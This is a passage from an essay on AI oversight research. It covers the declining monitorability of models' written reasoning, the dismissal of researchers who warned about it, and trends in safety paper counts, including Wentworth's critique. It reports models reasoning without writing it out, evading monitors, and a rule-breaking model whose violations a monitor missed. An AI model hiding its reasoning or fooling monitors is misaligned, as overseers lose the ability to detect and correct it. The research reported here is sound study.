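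Three more of its authors, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had joined OpenAI by then. The company dismissed them around the start of October. Korbak believes he was dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell from the public statements which account is right. The researchers' joint letter asked companies to stop making changes that reduce monitorability as long as they rely on it for safety, a firmer demand than any in the paper they had signed a year earlier.

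### Later findings and an attempted repair

In November OpenAI tried to find out what had caused the decline. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models reason without writing out their steps and how well they control what they write. Models that had become better at predicting text during pretraining were also better at this unwritten reasoning, as were models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they wrote.

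The last result is surprising because in the March study, one kind of reinforcement learning reduced control more than tenfold. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards and what data it uses. Pachocki and colleagues concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. But they called both measures imperfect, and Inc. Russia notes that in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

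The UK AI Security Institute had reached a similar conclusion before Astra's release. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews and found that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode unless developers intervened.

The Institute later found a case in which reading the reasoning made monitoring worse. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, according to Exame. In Baker's experiment, adding the reasoning had cut the miss rate from 40% to 5%. A plausible explanation in the reasoning may have led the monitor to treat a violation as harmless, much as a persuasive debater can mislead a judge. Two models from the same family may also make the same mistakes. OpenAI did not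 publish the number of records or explain the result, so it does not support a general rule, but it is a reason to test monitors with and without the reasoning.

None of this has reduced attention so far. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it measures monitorability during training and before release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) introduced the subject to a wider audience in December. A company whose safeguards depend on reading its models' reasoning has a reason to put more people on the problem when there is evidence that the reasoning is becoming less useful.

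Some researchers are trying to reverse the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning helps predict its output. The method needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. They tried it on three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, for example by training them to write very short reasoning, and monitorability improved in all three. The method may restore a model's habit of writing down what it is doing, but it can't make the writing necessary, so a model that can carry out a plan without writing could lose the habit again in later training.

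## Counts of papers and people, and the claim that researchers follow easy problems

In 2025 chain-of-thought monitoring seems to have produced more papers than any of the other three agendas. The paper counts come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a series of annual reviews that try to list all the technical work in the field. The reviewers sort papers and posts into about 70 agendas and, for many agendas, also estimate how many people work on them full-time.

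| Entry in the 2025 review | Papers and posts | Share of about 800 links |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 17 | 2.1% |
| Activation engineering, which includes steering | 15 | 1.9% |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 9 | 1.1% |
| Debate | 6 | 0.8% |
| Heuristic explanations, the Alignment Research Center's approach | 5 | 0.6% |

Iterated amplification has no entry, though Google DeepMind has a safety team called "amplified oversight". The five entries together account for about 6.5% of the links. The reviewers found 57 items on attacking current models to see how they misbehave and 44 on sparse autoencoders alone, so all four agendas were small parts of the field that year.

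### A list that grew faster than the field

The 2023, 2024 and 2025 reviews contain about 200, 300 and 800 links. The reviewers attribute the increase partly to a more thorough search, and they estimate in *Methodology* that the field grows by around 20% a year. Growth at that rate would have produced only about 360 links in 2025, so most of that year's increase came from changes in how the reviewers searched and what they included.

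This can reverse the apparent direction of a trend. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists 12 items under activation engineering, and the next year's review lists 15, an apparent rise of a quarter. But the agenda's share of all items fell from 4.0% (12 of 300) to 1.9% (15 of 800). If the extra searching in 2025 helped every agenda equally, the reviewers would have found only about seven items with their 2024 methods (15 divided by 2.2), a fall of more than 40%.

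Chain-of-thought monitoring still shows a large increase after the same correction. Its closest equivalent in 2024, an entry on making written reasoning faithful, had one item. The 17 items in 2025 become about eight after the correction, and the share of the list rose from 0.3% to 2.1%.

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation engineering | 6 (3.0%) | 12 (4.0%) | 15 (1.9%) |
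| Overseeing written reasoning | 2 (1.0%) | 1 (0.3%) | 17 (2.1%) |
| Debate | 1 (0.5%) | 4 (1.3%) | 6 (0.8%) |

Debate did not yet have its own entry in 2023 and 2024, so its figures for those years are counts of titles spread over several entries. They are rough minimums.

The extra searching probably did not help every agenda equally. In 2025 the reviewers collected every preprint with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract. This probably added more papers from academics than from people who write on forums. They also collected all the papers of about 120 safety researchers, which favours topics that established researchers were already working on.

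Comparing two agendas within the same year avoids some of these problems, because the length of the whole list no longer matters. In 2024 the reviewers listed 12 items on steering and one on chain-of-thought monitoring. In 2025 they listed 15 on steering and 17 on monitoring. Incomplete searching could explain this change only if the reviewers had found most of the steering work in 2024 but missed about a dozen papers on monitoring. That is unlikely, so the rise of chain-of-thought monitoring is the most reliable trend in these figures.

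### Where a paper is filed

The apparent decline of steering is much less reliable, because the reviewers changed their categories. In 2025 they also had entries on steering models while they run (4 items), monitoring concepts inside a model (11), and character training and persona steering (13), which included *Persona Vectors*. The four entries together contain 43 items, or 5.4% of the list, which would be an increase on 2024. Many of the 43 have little to do with steering, but the 12 items of 2024 were also mixed and included a study of probes. The reviews therefore don't show whether steering's share of the field rose or fell.

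Debate papers are also hard to count, because five of them, including the one on prover-estimator debate and the sketch of a safety case, appear under the heading "Black-box make-AI-solve-it". The total for 2025 is between 6 and 11, depending on how many of these five the reviewers also listed under debate. Even 11 would be 1.4% of the list, about the same share as in 2024.

Some papers count towards the wrong agenda. In 2023 Gavin filed contrast-consistent search, the best-known experiment on latent knowledge, under activation engineering. He filed Turpin's study of misleading explanations with the work of a group known for debate. Two of the nine items on latent knowledge in 2025 also appear under lie detection.

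A large count can also include a lot of criticism. Arb Research lists Anthropic's finding that reasoning models often fail to mention hints both as an output of chain-of-thought monitoring and as a critique of it. Papers that test an agenda and find problems still show attention to it, but counting all 17 papers as advances would overstate its progress.

Staff estimates can count the same person twice, just as paper counts can count the same paper twice. In 2023, Gavin had one entry on activation engineering as a way to understand models, with about 15 full-time workers, and another on using it to control them, with about 20. Both entries list the same outputs, and Alexander Turner and Andy Zou appear in both. The 2024 estimate was "10+?". If the 2023 entries describe mostly different people, staffing may have dropped from about 35 to little more than 10, but if they describe mostly the same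 people, it may hardly have changed.

The estimated number of people working on the oversight of written reasoning is a question mark for 2023, one for 2024, and between 10 and 100 for 2025. The 2025 estimate for latent knowledge is between 20 and 40, which falls within that range, so it is unclear from these figures which of the two had more people. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic that worked on debate have only a question mark for both 2023 and 2024.

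### Mistakes in the lists

The reviewers report spending about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025. For 70 agendas, the 2025 pace comes to about 140 hours, or around ten minutes per link. In 2023, Gavin warned that his post probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

In 2025 the reviewers also used language models to filter and sort about 3,000 candidate links before checking them by hand. After publication, a reader from AE Studio, a company whose research the review covers, reported that all three outputs in the company's entry had working links but nonexistent titles. The entry also cited a critique that nobody had written, with a placeholder instead of a web address. The reader suspected that a language model had invented them. The online version now has the real titles.

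The wrong titles did not affect the count, since there really were three outputs. The invented critique was a worse mistake, because some people use the reviews to learn what objections an agenda has faced. One bad entry doesn't show that there were others, but other errors could go unnoticed because few entries have a reader who knows every paper that should be in them.

### A fall in papers that disappeared

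A larger study shows how a gap in the data can look like a loss of interest. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, gathered 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 preprints, along with books, blogs and transcripts. Forum posts and preprints together rose from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, partly because the forum opened only in 2018.

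The number of preprints, however, seemed to drop sharply after 2019. The researchers suspected that they had missed recent work, so they trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the other papers that alignment papers cite, and applied it to preprints from the main AI category. When they included the papers it found, the number of preprints grew about as fast as the number of forum posts, which showed that the apparent drop came from a flaw in the collection. The classifier scored only 0.75 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, so some of the added papers were probably irrelevant.

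Kirchner and colleagues also found that theoretical work tends to appear on the forum and applied work among the preprints. A count of posts, such as the one for iterated amplification on LessWrong, will therefore track arguments about an idea better than experiments on it, while the reverse would be true of a count of preprints.

To identify subfields, the researchers had a program group the articles by the meaning of their titles and abstracts. They set the number of groups at five and labelled them agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. None corresponds to any of the four agendas. Paul Christiano is among the five most prolific authors in both tool alignment and value alignment, so his work was spread over at least two groups. The researchers caution that articles with similar wording may belong to different agendas.

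Even a perfect count would not explain why attention rose. The 2025 review covers the twelve months to the end of November 2025, so its total of 17 for chain-of-thought monitoring combines Baker's experiments from March, the position paper from July, and any work they inspired. The total can't show which of the two attracted people to the topic.

### Teams, methods and "charisma"

The reviewers described their 2025 agendas as "less charisma-based and more about solution type". This could mean that researchers had become less inclined to follow well-known people, or only that the reviewers had chosen different headings. The second reading seems more likely because the remark comes from a list of changes to the review.

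The entries on debate also support it. In 2024 the relevant headings included "Deepmind Scalable Alignment" and "Anthropic: Bowman/Perez", while in 2025 the heading was just "Debate". But some of the same people were still doing the work. Jonah Brown-Cohen, whom the 2024 reviewers named under the DeepMind heading, co-wrote the prover-estimator paper listed in the 2025 review.

Other evidence suggests a real change. In 2024 the reviewers named only Daniel Kokotajlo and his organisation, the AI Futures Project, under faithful written reasoning. A year later they named more than a dozen people and listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as funders. AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they are working against their developers, spread similarly. In 2024 the reviewers put the number of people working on it at nine, and everyone they named was at Redwood Research. In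 2025 they also listed four other organisations. An agenda with staff at several competing companies can continue after its founder leaves.

Authorship would be a better test than headings. Figures from Kirchner and colleagues allow a rough calculation for the period up to 2022. In alignment foundations, the five most prolific authors have 444 of the group's 988 articles to their names, which is 45%, or somewhat less if they wrote some together. In tool alignment, which deals with systems such as language models, the top five have 75 of 593, or at most 13%. Some parts of the field thus depended much more on a few people than others did. Repeating the calculation for 2025 would not require trusting the reviewers' headings.

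### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

John Wentworth, who had criticised factored cognition in 2022, criticised the field more broadly in a December 2024 forum post, *The Field of AI Alignment*. He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He argued that the field rewards people for working on problems they can make progress on, even if solving those problems won't prevent a disaster.

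Wentworth started from the claim that a few hard problems are the real obstacles to making very capable AI safe, and that most researchers work on something else. He largely took this for granted and said he was not trying to persuade people who disagreed. In the rest of the post, he explained how this could happen in a field full of sincere people.

Part of his explanation is selection. Suppose that 100 people enter the field, and half choose an easy problem and half a hard one. After a year, most of those with an easy problem have a paper, which helps them get a grant or a job. Most of those with a hard problem have nothing to show, and many leave. If 40 people with easy problems and 10 with hard ones remain, four-fifths of the field now works on easy problems, although nobody has changed their mind. The next year's newcomers look for mentors among those who stayed.

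Wentworth also thinks people do change what they work on, often without noticing. A researcher starts on a hard problem, gets stuck, and replaces it with an easier one that sounds similar. Companies add another kind of selection. In his example, a chief executive called Sam asks two safety thinkers, Eliezer and Paul, for advice. Eliezer's view is incompatible with racing to build advanced AI, but with some effort Paul's can be made to fit, so Sam adopts a version of it as company policy. The names obviously refer to Sam Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano.

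If this is right, an agenda's popularity is poor evidence that it will help. Wentworth's remedy was to recruit people with stronger technical skills, at about the level of a postdoctoral physicist, who might make progress on the hard problems.

The selection part of the argument is plausible, and it would apply to almost any science. The starting claim is more doubtful, because it requires knowing in advance which problems are the real obstacles. People who work on debate or latent knowledge can reply that partial progress is useful. A probe that is sometimes wrong still helps if it makes different mistakes from the other safeguards, as Mallen and colleagues argued, and a critic that keeps a model from exploiting its judge helps even if it would miss some lies. No one has a good way to work on the harder problems directly, and working on easier versions may be how researchers learn to approach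 them.

The disagreement depends mainly on what happens to a partial method as AI systems become more capable. If the method gets worse gradually, developers have a warning and some time to improve it. If it works well until a system is clever enough to defeat it, and then fails with no visible sign, its earlier success will have made people too confident. The Alignment Research Center chose its worst-case standard to guard against this undetected failure, while most experimenters on latent knowledge are in effect relying on the decline being gradual.

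### Whether the counts support him

Work on latent knowledge seems to support Wentworth's claim that researchers follow easy problems. The 2025 reviewers list nine papers on the easier problem, reading knowledge from existing models, and five on the heuristic explanations that the Center hopes will work in the worst case.

But paper counts are a biased measure of effort. If ten people work on each problem, and those on the easy one write two papers a year each while those on the hard one write one every two years, the yearly totals will be 20 and 5. A reader would conclude that the field had abandoned the hard problem, even though the same number of people worked on each. Gavin's 2023 entry for the Center lists its output as "Nothing public", although its researchers worked throughout the year. The 2025 reviewers acknowledge the bias, writing that they "mostly capture legible work on legible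 problems", meaning things that people can already write a paper about.

The review also shows that theoretical work had continued. It lists ten items on natural abstractions, the agenda Wentworth works on, and ten on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are. Each has more items than debate but far fewer than the 57 for attacks on current models, though an attack on a chatbot may take only a week to carry out and write up.

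Kirchner's authorship figures fit the selection explanation better. Alignment foundations was the largest of the five groups, with 31% of the articles, so people were publishing on hard theoretical questions before 2022. But up to 45% of that work came from five people, including Wentworth. Work in tool alignment, where a newcomer could run an experiment on a language model, was spread much more widely. We would expect this pattern if few newcomers managed to stay in theory, but also if theorists posted more often, because a short forum note counts as one article, just like a paper that took a large team a year.

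In 2023, Gavin similarly suspected, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability already had enough people working on it. He wrote that it was an excellent way into the field, with plenty of projects that others had prepared for beginners. Activation steering had the same advantages and grew at about the same time.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is harder to explain this way. Reading what a model writes was one of the easiest experiments to run in 2023, and Lanham had already described tests that others could copy. If researchers mainly chose easy problems, more of them should have taken this one up before 2025. Ease may have been necessary for the later rise, but it can't explain why the rise came when it did.

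The defence of partial progress implies that researchers should leave a method once tests show that it isn't useful, whereas Wentworth's account implies that they should carry on because it still produces publishable work. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders and said it was making them a lower priority. But the field as a whole was still expanding. The reviewers listed 44 items on sparse autoencoders that year, more than for any agenda except attacks on current models, and raised their estimate of full-time staff from 10–50 to 50–100.

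Even so, several of the 44 are critical, including one whose title is a question about whether sparse autoencoders are useful. Others must have been nearly finished when DeepMind announced its decision. Showing whether researchers left would require the counts for 2026 and 2027. The selection argument also needs evidence that the reviews don't collect, because it is about people who quit because they had nothing to publish, and a list of publications is unlikely to include them.
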